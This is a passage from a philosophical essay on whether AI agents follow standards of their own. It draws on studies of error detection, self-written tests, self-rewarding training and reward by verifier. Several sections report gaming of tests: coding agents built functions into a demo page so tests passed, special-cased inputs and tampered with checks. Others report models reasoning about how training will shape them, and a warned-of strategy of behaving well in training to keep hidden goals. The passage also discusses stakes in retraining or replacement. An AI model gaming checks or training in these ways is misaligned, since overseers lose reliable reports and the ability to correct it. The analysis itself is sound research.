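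A language model's stated confidence in an answer can differ from its internal signals of whether the answer is right. In one study that Agolli cites, a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's own judgement of whether its answers were true scored 0.74. In another, a model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice. By contrast, confidence expressed in words did not guide models' decisions about when to abstain from answering.

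Agolli then imagines an agent that has been warned about 1,000 of its conclusions. Of these, 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. The agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. When the agent assesses itself, it cannot use this signal and relies on a different clue.

| | Sound | Unsound |
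|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps it, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Agent keeps it, self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Agent drops it, self-assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Agent drops it, self-assessment rejects | 3 | 836 |

The agent scores +1 for each sound conclusion it keeps and −1 for each unsound one. Keeping everything scores −800, dropping everything scores 0, and following the signal scores 95 − 45, or +50. Giving the self-assessment a veto would lower the score to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto would change only the 101 cases in the second row, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those.

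The self-assessment is still useful in this example. Only 1 in 39 of the kept conclusions it approves is unsound, compared with 44 in 101 of those it rejects, so the agent can use the rejections to choose which conclusions to verify before reporting them. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that wrongly concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, and keeps the conclusion even though its self-assessment has correctly found it unsupported. Nobody could tell from the disagreement alone whether an agent was like the first or the second. Training an agent so that its self-assessment agrees with the conclusions it keeps could therefore improve its reasoning or merely teach it to approve of whatever it does.

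Agolli does not claim that any current system works like the imagined agent. The studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Nobody has shown that such a signal guides a model after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment. An experimenter could test this by changing the signal to see whether only the agent's decision changes, then changing the evaluator's record to see whether only the self-assessment changes.

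If such an agent exists, it is not obvious which of its processes counts as detecting error. Bickhard requires that a mismatch be able to influence what the system does next, which rules out information that only a probe can read and written doubts that affect nothing. Both processes in Agolli's agent meet this requirement, because the signal determines what the agent keeps and the self-assessment can determine what it verifies. The signal has the stronger claim when it comes to correcting the conclusion, and Bickhard required detection for the sake of correction.

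But a signal that guides revision may be only a level of confidence. Low confidence could make a model more likely to give up an answer even if nothing had conflicted with it. To count as error detection, the signal would have to come from a comparison, either with an anticipated result or, on Bielecka and Miłkowski's view, with something else the system represents. Agolli allows for this, since the signal could come from a learned check on particular steps of the reasoning. The CountDown model makes roughly this kind of comparison, and its decision to stop searching depends on the result.

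This also affects what a user can learn by asking a model to check its answer. When the model says it has found no mistake, it is reporting its self-assessment, but the process that would have made it revise the answer may have detected one.

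## What would make a standard the agent's own

DeepSeek's proof-writing model grades its own proofs using a scoring guide that people wrote. Whether that makes the standard theirs rather than the model's depends on which of at least four meanings of "own" we use.

- Origin: the system produced the standard.
- Guidance: the standard affects what the system does even when no check is present.
- Authority: the system can question the standard or revise it.
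- Stake: missing the standard matters to the system's continued existence.

The table applies these readings to a thermostat, two pupils with an answer key, and a coding agent.

| Reading | Thermostat | Pupil who wants to match the key | Pupil who wants the sums to be right | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | No: the householder chose the setpoint | No | No: other people worked out arithmetic | Usually not, though it writes some tests |
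| Guidance | No: without a temperature reading, the setpoint has no effect | No: without a key, there is nothing to match | Yes: the pupil takes care even without a key | Partly |
| Authority | No | No: the pupil copies a misprint | Over the key, but not over arithmetic | Sometimes, over a test |
| Stake | No | No | No, if it means survival | Disputed |

The pupil who wants the sums to be right is the clearest example here of someone with a standard of their own. But this pupil did not invent arithmetic and does not depend on correct answers to survive. If the example is sound, owning a standard does not require origin or stake, and guidance and authority matter more.

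*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a standard guides coding agents when no check is present. The researchers had two agents rebuild a data table for web pages as a library that other programs could reuse. Their 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built a real library every time, but it passed only 148 to 189 tests. In 11 other runs, the agents used the tests while they worked and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, the agent had built at least one of four main functions into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled one library's code for resizing columns, the page still passed all 29 resizing tests.

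The instructions asked for reusable parts in every run. The request therefore guided the agents when they had no tests, but often did not when they had them. The evidence is 18 runs of one task, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

Agents also seldom recheck their earlier work unprompted. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in stages, without telling them whether the earlier stages worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The errors hurt later work, as agents passed the tests of new behaviour in only 22.6% of stages after a failure, compared with 70.2% after a success. The agents' own tests rarely went back to earlier stages, which suggests that they were not looking for errors. The figures may still reflect a lack of skill, since someone can care about being right and still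 miss mistakes.

Authority over a standard is also limited, because it means being able to correct that standard by relying on another. An agent that rejects the faulty February test relies on the calendar, and a pupil who corrects the answer key relies on arithmetic.

### The argument that the standard belongs to the designers

The case against calling the standard the agent's own has three premises.

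1. A norm is a system's own only if it arises from that system's activity.
2. Other people set the tests that agents run and the rewards that train their models.
3. Nothing in the agent's continuation depends on meeting those tests or earning those rewards.

It follows that the agent consults the standard without owning it.

The argument needs two claims about agents, that other people set their tests and that nothing depends on the results, because a norm could arise from a system's activity in either of two ways. The system might produce the standard, or it might keep itself going by meeting it. A bacterium is an example of the second, since it did not decide that sugar is good for it but lives on sugar. If both claims are true of an agent, it has neither connection to the standard.

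This argument does not rely on guidance or authority. Anyone who thinks they are enough to make a norm the system's own will reject the premise that a norm must arise from the system's activity, so that premise needs a separate defence.

### Norms from self-maintenance

Bickhard defends this view by distinguishing two ways in which things last. An atom needs nothing from its surroundings and stays as it is until something hits it hard enough. A candle flame goes out if it is cut off from the air. Some processes of this second sort, such as a reaction in a vat that pumps supply with chemicals, continue only because of outside help. But the flame helps keep itself alight. Its heat melts the wax and vaporizes it in the wick, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste.

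A candle flame cannot do anything different when its wax runs out. A bacterium can change its behaviour, swimming when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbling when it is heading towards less, so it can keep maintaining itself as conditions change.

On this account, a process serves a function when it helps keep such a system in existence. The parts of an organism also depend on one another. The rest of the body needs the heart to pump, for example, because blood cannot otherwise carry oxygen around it. A heart that stops has failed by a standard that comes from the body's own workings, and no designer, observer or history of selection has to supply it.

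This explains why a heartbeat affects whether the body continues, but not why the body ought to continue. A flame that goes out has stopped, but it would be odd to say that it has failed. Bickhard answers that stability is not itself normative, and that functions exist only in relation to it. But then the heart fails relative to the body's survival, much as a faulty February function fails relative to the user's request. The relation to survival is special only if there is better reason to base a system's norms on its own continuation than on anything else, which critics of the premise would dispute.

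Survival also cannot easily explain norms such as getting leap years right. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) offer a way to extend the account, arguing that a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through action and has its own norms. Somebody who identifies as a philosopher wants to write a good paper, and struggling over the sentences helps to preserve that identity. On this view, a person's way of living and acting has to continue, as well as their body.

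Barandiaran and Almendros use three conditions for agency, which they apply both to a bacterium and to language models.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings | Met: its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | Not met: people build and maintain it |
| Normativity: what the system needs in order to continue determines what is good or bad for it | Met: sugar is good for it and poison is bad | Not met: it faces no such risk, and its training goal comes from outside |
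| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | Met: it moves itself towards sugar | Partly met: it reacts to prompts, but what it writes can guide its later steps |

The last condition excludes help from others. A nurse may give a patient exactly what the patient needs, but the patient is not acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue against language models partly on the grounds that the models never realize they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. This is out of date, since reasoning models now sometimes correct themselves unprompted. But that affects only whether models can detect errors, not the claims that nothing is at risk for them or that the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, is "completely extrinsic" to their operation.

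Many agents run tests habitually, but this may not give them norms of their own, even if norms can come from habits. A human habit fades without exercise, whereas a model's weights are fixed after training. Its tendency to run tests is the same after a thousand runs as after none, and would survive years of storage on a disk. During training, a model's actions can strengthen its later tendencies, but the verifier determines which ones.

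The most serious objection to the premise is that it treats a norm's source as more important than its present role. A pupil's standard comes from teachers, but it is the pupil's own because of how the pupil now uses it. A defender of the premise can reply that learning was the pupil's own activity, but must then explain why a model's training is different.

### Tests that agents write themselves

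Agents set some of their own tests. For example, the agent working on the February function might add a check that February 2100 has 28 days, although the user never mentioned that year. The agent would have chosen both the year and the expected answer.

How often agents write their own tests depends heavily on the model. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the same 500 software problems, using a prompt that recommended testing but left the details to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and MiniMax M2 for 98.6%.

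Many of these files set few standards. In tests from the five models that wrote enough to compare, lines that print a result outnumbered assertions, which state what a result should be. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such prints and five assertions. Printing a value doesn't set a standard by itself, although the model may compare the value with what it expected.

The tests also made little measurable difference to how many problems the models solved. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 27 problems it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, so its total stayed at 359. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer problems when told not to write tests, but neither drop was statistically significant.

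Even a test that an agent writes can be wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a user who asked for more thorough tests of a function that interprets years. The agent wrote a test that expected 1961, but the function returned 1936. According to the analysis, the function was right and the agent had misunderstood it. Choosing the expected value didn't make it correct, because the correct value depended on how the function was supposed to work.

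Agents often make mistakes when they write checks. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four agents write checks from a written specification for each of 291 tasks. The checks were faithful to the specification in 45% to 63% of tasks. They missed a violation in 18% to 35% and rejected correct work in 15% to 27%. A check can be unfaithful only if it is supposed to match something else, here the specification the agent was given.

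An agent that writes its own test therefore supplies one standard but is still subject to another. So is a pupil who writes an answer key, and we wouldn't conclude that the pupil has no standards. Self-written tests are better evidence that a standard guides the agent than that the standard originated with it, because an agent that adds the year 2100 as a test case unasked is checking for something that no existing test required.

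Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, go further by letting a model set its own training tasks. The model plants a bug in a real program and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it. In a second role, it sees what was removed from the tests and must repair the program. It learns from both roles. After this training, its score on a standard benchmark rose by 10.4 percentage points, and it outperformed a model trained on tasks that people had written or selected.

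The model decides what to break and which tests will define the repair. But the test files must already exist in the program, so programmers usually wrote the expected results. Wei and colleagues decided what counts as a good bug, because they chose the reward for planting one. A bug that passes their validity checks gets a reward of 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts in which the model repairs it, except that a bug it always or never repairs gets −0.8. A bug repaired in one attempt out of eight therefore gets 0.775, and one repaired in half the attempts gets 0.1.

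### Models trained on their own judgements

A model could also supply its own reward. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about sound recordings by having a copy of the model compare several of its lines of reasoning in pairs. Each line's reward is its average score across these comparisons, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The paper calls this supervision by "the model's own standard", but the training gives equal weight to a separate reward for the outcome, so the model's judgement is not the only standard.

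Training that relies on the model's judgement alone often goes wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when the same weights are used to produce and judge answers, the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judge becomes more lenient. Without a correction, the model can drift towards approving almost everything. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but its accuracy later fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Supplying correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

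Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested two substitutes for a verifier. One rewarded a model for confidence, and performance collapsed in every setting. The other rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, which helped only models with extra mathematical training. A general model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output, which always matched the majority.

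These results support the view that self-generated rewards only postpone the question of where the standard comes from, since training usually worked only with some outside source of correct answers. But they also count against requiring that an agent's own standard originate with the agent. If a model's approval were the whole standard, the model could meet it by approving everything, and nothing would count as a mistake. A system must be able to violate a norm of correctness even when it approves its own answer. The pupil can be wrong about arithmetic in this way because the pupil did not make it up, and it would be strange if that same fact prevented the standard from being the pupil's own.

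### Whether retraining or replacement is a stake

The remaining premise is that the agent's continued existence does not depend on meeting the standard. One objection is that developers retrain models that give wrong answers and replace models that perform badly. Whether this gives an agent a stake in meeting the standard depends on what is supposed to continue.

If the agent is a single run, meeting the standard ends the agent instead of keeping it going. A coding agent usually stops when its tests pass and keeps working when they fail.

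A stake in keeping its weights unchanged would give a model no general reason to answer correctly, because failure does not reliably predict whether the weights will change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training leaves the weights as they are when the model always fails a problem, just as it does when the model always solves one. It is also unclear why a change of weights would be bad for the model, since people change when they learn and do not usually regard this as a threat to their existence.

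The objection is stronger if the thing that continues is the model's use. People keep paying for the computers that run the model if it gives good results and otherwise switch to another model. The model's activity thus helps secure the electricity it needs, somewhat as the flame's heat draws in oxygen. This help depends on human decisions, but that does not seem decisive, because farm animals also depend on people who keep the productive ones.

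The prospect of replacement is not enough to give an agent a norm of its own, because people also replace kettles that don't work, and a kettle has no norm of its own. Bickhard's distinction between the flame and the bacterium suggests what is missing. The bacterium detects a change in its conditions and responds in a way that helps it to continue, whereas the kettle does nothing to avoid replacement. An agent that worked more carefully because it detected that poor work would lead to its replacement would be more like the bacterium. But an agent responds to an ordinary failed test in the same way whether or not anyone will ever replace the model, so it is not responding to the threat of replacement.

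Even an agent with a stake in continuing would not clearly own the standard of correct code. Its own norm would be to stay in use, with correct code only a means to that. If it could stay in use by making bad code look good, that norm would give it no reason to do better. It would be like a pupil who does sums correctly only to avoid punishment. The premise is therefore plausible for present agents, but a stake in continuing would not give them the better pupil's concern for getting the sums right.

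### Whether a system that maximizes can follow a norm

Radha Sarma argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that language models trained on human ratings cannot respond to norms at all. The argument does not depend on self-maintenance.

1. A system governed by a norm must treat some violations as impermissible, not merely as costly. It must also be able to stop when it is about to commit one.
2. Training combines every value into a single number, the reward. If accuracy adds 100 to the reward, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
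3. The trained model always produces the output that scores best, apart from some randomness. A refusal is just another output that happened to score best.
4. The model therefore has no boundary that enough reward could not outweigh, so no norm governs it.

Sarma compares a human pilot with an autopilot when their instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from the bad data, while the pilot stops relying on the instruments because it would be wrong to continue. On Sarma's demanding view, a standard governs a system only if the system can refuse to trade it away.

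The argument's weak point is its inference that a model trained on a single number will be a maximizer in use. A model in use need not calculate a reward, and the program that did so during training is no longer running. Training favours whatever internal mechanism earned high rewards, and different mechanisms can earn the same ones. Suppose the reward is 1 for code that passes and 0 for code that fails. One model might weigh the chance of failure against the effort of another check, while another might never submit code it has found to be faulty. If they submit the same code in training, they earn the same rewards, and their behaviour would differ only in a new situation, such as when the user is in a hurry.

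Sarma makes nearly the same point about people. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it produced brains that follow their own internal logic rather than calculating reproductive success at each moment. Sarma concludes that people can hold boundaries that evolution's criterion does not override. If selection by one measure can produce such a mechanism in people, training by one measure cannot show that models lack it. Sarma replies that maximization determines every step an AI model takes, but only some of what people do. But that is the claim in dispute, and the training procedure alone does not establish it. The CountDown model's checking, for instance, depended on a few attention heads, and nothing in that experiment required the model to estimate a reward.

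When there is no random choice, the model outputs the most probable text, so Sarma could say that it still chooses the highest-scoring output. But "score" now means probability, not reward, and the most probable text can be a refusal or a decision to stop. Any system can be described as maximizing something, just as the broken thermostat can be described as having a goal of 20 degrees. Sarma rightly says that theories describing all human behaviour as optimization are too flexible to settle whether norms govern people, and for the same reason such a description cannot settle whether norms govern models.

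Sarma also points out that cleverly worded prompts can get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, and that models often agree with users who are wrong. This suggests that many of their boundaries give way under pressure. People's boundaries also give way, but Sarma treats a human lapse as a failure to use an ability and a model's lapse as a sign that the ability is absent. Treating them differently requires independent evidence about the mechanisms. A useful experiment would gradually increase the pressure on a model and examine its internal activity to find out whether the model was weighing the norm against the user's approval or had failed to recognize that the norm applied.

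## Whether training by reward gives a system goals and functions

The argument that an agent's standards belong to its designers depends on the premise that a norm must arise from the system's own activity. Bickhard defends this premise by starting from systems that keep themselves going. Many philosophers of biology start from a trait's history instead. On their view, a kidney has the function of filtering blood because earlier kidneys did so, which helped animals survive and pass on their kidneys to offspring. A kidney that stops filtering has therefore failed to perform its function, whatever anyone thinks of it. Only effects that helped in this way count as functions. The thumping noise a heart makes did not help animals reproduce, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective.

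If training selects features of a model in the same way, the model could have functions, and so standards of success, without a body to maintain.

### From kidneys to trained networks

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution favoured these cells because their activity correlated with real edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that learning, like evolution, can give a system functions.

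Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the idea to language models. Training keeps the combinations of weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that improve fitness. Genetic mutations are random, whereas a training program calculates which changes would reduce the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does not matter, because both processes create "a clear sense of a goal".

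It is less obvious whether a language model's functions concern the world or only text. In pretraining, the model only learns to predict text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that a model could do this well in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Such training would give it functions that concern only text. Goldstein and Levinstein think a model can predict text by keeping track of the world, as when it has to continue a physics textbook.

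Grindrod says that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely partly on fine-tuning to argue that language models can represent the world. In their view, training a chatbot on people's judgements of whether its answers are true selects for agreement with the world. Grindrod replies that such fine-tuning contributes too little to a model's abilities to determine whether it represents the world. This reply is weaker against training with verifiable rewards, which greatly improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics. When the verifier is a test suite, the reward also depends on what the code does when it runs, not on anyone's opinion of it.

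Training can make an ability more common without selecting it for its effects. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards sometimes improved a model's arithmetic. Because those rewards did not favour right answers, the training did not give the model the function of answering correctly, though accurate rewards could.

Even a real function may belong to a part of a system rather than the whole. A heart has the function of pumping, but it pursues no goal. The attention heads that check solutions in the CountDown model may likewise have a function but no goal. To show that a norm applies to the agent itself, the argument has to establish goals as well as functions.

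### How rewards could give rise to goals

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only some kinds of training produce goals. The argument starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird tries red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck at them. It now pecks when its visual system is in a certain state, and it learned to do so partly because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because of this history.

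Butlin thinks this account is too permissive. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, meets Dretske's conditions because it learned to output "panda" when it is in an internal state that goes with pictures of pandas. Yet it does not seem to pursue anything. It learned by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct label after each picture, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

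In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct output, and its output affects its next input. To do well, it must learn which outputs lead to situations where more reward is available. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

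Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot can pick up a coin worth 1, which ends the episode, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a prize worth 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each estimate moves by the full amount. When the robot first takes the prize, the estimate for taking it rises by 10 + 0 − 0, to 10. The next time the robot opens the door, the estimate for opening it rises by 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, to 9. The door now has a higher estimate than the coin, so the robot will tend to choose it, although opening the door has never earned a reward.

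Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, because the system produces an output for what it makes possible later. On this account, a system is an agent if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to this instrumental value. The same process gives it goals. We can explain its outputs by their tendency to increase reward over a whole course of interaction, and the system as a whole, not one of its parts, interacts with the environment.

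How a system learned matters as well as what it does. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a network to copy every move the robot makes, but Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent. The value of opening the door would explain the examples the copy learned from, but would play no part in the copy's own learning. The robot remains an agent after its training ends because that training still explains what it does.

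These are goals in a minimal sense. Butlin uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of better or worse performance, and does not claim that a system with a goal has the goal in mind.

### A coding agent and a model that gives one answer

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same task eight times during training and earns a reward of 1 whenever its final code passes. In four attempts it first reads a file that explains which calendar the project uses, and three of these attempts pass. Only one of the other four attempts passes. Since half of the attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. Training therefore reinforces three of the attempts in which the agent read the file and discourages one. The agent becomes more likely to read the file, although reading it earned no reward by itself.

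This resembles Monte Carlo control, a form of reinforcement learning that records how much reward followed each action. Butlin considers this method sufficient for agency, even though it does not require the system to represent which situation an action leads to. The coding agent therefore passes if it learned from its own attempts. An agent that learned only to imitate recordings of successful runs would fail, like the copy of the robot, even if it issued the same commands.

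Whether a reasoning model rewarded for one final answer is an agent depends on what counts as an output. If the whole response is a single output, it doesn't affect the model's next input. The standard example of a problem of this form is choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and Butlin denies that systems for such problems are generally agents. But a language model writes its response piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Writing down an intermediate result can make a correct answer more likely, and training can reinforce it for that reason.

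Butlin's remarks on language models support counting piece by piece. On Butlin's account, a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs did not affect its inputs during training. Reward training on written reasoning removes that obstacle and also evaluates whole sequences, as Butlin requires. A reasoning model trained this way therefore meets Butlin's conditions for agency, though the only environment it acts on is its own text. That seems enough for a minimal goal, since a person doing long division on paper also acts on little besides the page.

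| System | Do its outputs affect its later inputs during training? | Does it have a goal on Butlin's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent rewarded for its own multi-step runs | Yes: its commands change files and bring back results | Yes |
| Coding agent trained only to imitate recorded runs | No | No |
| Reasoning model rewarded for its final answer | Yes, through its own text | Yes, if each piece of text counts as an output |
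| Model rewarded for an answer of a single word | No | No |

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. A coding agent that predicted how several patches would do on the tests and then chose one would be closer to such a system than an agent that only reacts to failed tests.

A goal can belong to one creature even though another chose what to select for. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, but the tendency to circle a flock is the dog's. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because a dog also has a body to maintain. Still, a critic who says that an agent's goal belongs to its developers needs a better reason than that they chose the reward.

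### Objections to functions fixed by history

Bickhard imagines a lion that springs into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in a zoo. Its heart pumps and its kidneys filter, but they have no evolutionary history, so on the selection view they have no functions. A milder version of the problem occurs in real evolution. When an organ first does something useful, it has not yet been selected for doing it, so on this view it does not yet have that function.

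Butlin accepts that a human replica formed by chance in a swamp would likewise not be an agent at first. On Butlin's account, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. A trained model copied to another computer would still count as an agent, because its weights result from the original training. The imitating coding agent is a harder case, because two agents could respond identically to every task and yet only one would have goals.

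Bickhard objects more generally that if two lions work in exactly the same way and only one has functions, then having a function makes no difference to how anything works. A kidney's history can explain how it came to exist, but that history is not part of what the kidney now does. On Bickhard's account, the new lion's heart serves a function from its first beat because it helps keep the lion alive.

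A defender of the selection view can concede that a function is not an extra cause but still argue that a system's history explains something that its present workings do not. Butlin compares the image classifier AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. Neither does much reasoning between receiving an image and producing an output, but only DQN produces its outputs because of what they lead to. This is a good reason to include history in an explanation of behaviour, but history does not explain how a system detects its own errors.

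Bickhard also considers the selection view circular, because evolution could favour early kidneys only if filtering blood was already useful, and usefulness is a norm. A defender can answer that selection requires only a difference in how many offspring animals leave, which is a fact rather than a norm. In training, the corresponding fact is that some answers received more reward than the group's average.

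That answer avoids the circle but does not explain why selection should create norms when other processes do not. Butlin discusses a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. This effect keeps the leak going, yet it does not seem to be the leak's function. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Butlin counts natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions because they produce complex systems that achieve their results robustly. This is a reason to treat training like evolution, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that evolution creates norms.

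### What the training selected

Even if training creates functions, it may not determine which ones. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a view on which a toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, because toads with such states were better at hunting flies. Grindrod says that a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has mistaken the dirt for a fly. If the frog's state represented only something small, dark and moving, the frog would have made no mistake. As long as nearly all the small, dark, moving things around were flies, both descriptions of what the state represents fit the history equally well.

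Training with a verifier raises the same problem, because a model's training history might give it either the function of solving the task or the function of satisfying the verifier.

| The answer | The verifier | Reward | Success at solving the task? | Success at satisfying the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 0 | No | No |
| Wrong | Accepts it | 1 | No | Yes |
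| Right | Rejects it | 0 | Yes | No |

If the verifier never makes a mistake, only the first two rows occur and the two standards always agree, so more training of the same kind cannot separate them. It may then be clear from the optimization process that there is a goal, but not which goal it is.

Actual verifiers make mistakes. If one misjudges 1% of 100,000 answers, the reward matches the verifier's judgment rather than the truth in 1,000 cases. This seems to show that training selected for satisfying the verifier. Butlin's account also suggests this, since it explains a system's outputs by their contribution to reward.

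But similar reasoning would give every organ the function of helping the animal to reproduce, because evolution never favours filtering blood for its own sake. We say the kidney's function is to filter blood because that is its particular contribution. A model's ability to apply the rule for century years contributes right answers, which the verifier accepts, whereas a habit of special-casing contributes accepted answers whether or not they are right. The same training process could therefore give these two features different functions, while the system as a whole had the goal of earning reward. We could not tell from the training history which feature will prevail when the task and the verifier conflict.

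A more detailed training history would help in some cases. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements might show whether a habit spread by producing right answers or by exploiting the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier made no mistakes, the measurements could not separate the standard of being right from the standard of passing the verifier, so we would also need to see what the model does when the two conflict.

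### Models that reason about their own training

Some AI models reason about how training is shaping them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. When deciding how to act, it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training.

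OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and at other times considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. It also used its own behaviour to infer what training had rewarded, and sometimes wrote requests to exclude its outputs from training or to give an attempt a negative reward. A request for a negative reward is hard to reconcile with a simple pursuit of reward, unless training had rewarded such requests.

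This reasoning bears on whether a model has a stake in meeting a standard. A model that changes its behaviour because it expects training to alter how it behaves later is responding to a possible change to itself. In that respect it is somewhat more like the bacterium than an agent that merely repairs code after a failed test.

Suppose a model in training believes that one answer is right but expects the verifier to reward another. It reasons that giving its own answer would cause training to make it less honest, so it gives the expected one. A single episode like this would be good evidence that the model can distinguish being right from being rewarded, even if its training had never separated the two. It would be much weaker evidence that the model has anything at stake. The model might be repeating ideas from human writing about AI systems that resist training, and Zhao and colleagues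 found that many of the reasoning steps a model writes have almost no effect on its answer. The strategy could also backfire, because the reward would reinforce giving the expected answer instead of the one the model believes.

An experimenter could learn more by giving a model the same problems many times and telling it in half the trials that its developers will not train on its answers. A consistent difference between the two halves would show that the prospect of training influences the model. It would not show that being changed is bad for the model, since the model might protect its current tendencies only because doing so had earned rewards.

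Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research has also found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned about their own situation more often as reinforcement learning went on. Even if the concern arose this way, it could still be the model's own, since evolution presumably produced our fear of death by selection too.

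GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals intact, and pursue them afterwards. Both models would be protecting a standard from change, but a model might do that out of loyalty to its developers, as an employee might defend a company's rules out of loyalty to the company without otherwise caring about them.

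## What test tampering and special-casing show about the norm an agent follows

An agent whose norm is to pass the tests behaves differently from one whose norm is to do the task well only when passing the tests differs from doing the task well. In those cases, an agent can special-case the tested inputs, or tamper with the tests by changing or disabling a check instead of meeting it. Researchers call both reward hacking, a term that covers any way of satisfying a check while defeating its purpose.

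Agents' behavior in such cases is evidence about which standard guides them. It does not directly show whether that standard is their own, but that question is hard to answer without knowing which standard they follow.

### Four hypotheses about a faulty test

Suppose a user wants the February function to follow the calendar but includes the faulty test that expects 29 days in 2100, and the agent knows the calendar rule.

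The agent might aim to pass the visible check, whatever the check requires. It might aim to do what the user wants and treat the tests only as evidence that it has done so. It might do whatever training rewarded in similar situations. Or it might have no single norm, only habits that vary with the wording of the request, the kind of task and the tools available.

| Hypothesis | The test for 2100 is faulty | Held-out tests exist | The user forbids shortcuts | The user permits shortcuts |
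|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the visible check | Returns 29 for 2100 and reports success | Fails them whenever a wrong function is easier to write | Takes shortcuts anyway, unless something checks for them | Takes shortcuts |
| Do what the user wants | Returns 28 and tells the user that the test is wrong | Passes them as far as its skill allows | Takes none | Takes one only if it serves the user's purpose |
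| Do what training rewarded | Returns 29 if training rewarded passing faulty tests | Fails them where training never checked | Takes none if training penalized breaking such bans | Takes them if training rewarded doing so |
| Habits that vary with context | Either, depending on details | Fails them on some kinds of task and not others | Obeys some wordings and not others | Varies |

"Do what training rewarded" can fit almost any result, because companies publish little about what they reward, and even a full training history may not determine which function training gave the model. Researchers can test it better in experiments where they control the training. The habit hypothesis is also flexible, but its one distinctive prediction is that a model could cheat more than its rivals in one setting and less in another.

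### Tests that a correct program fails

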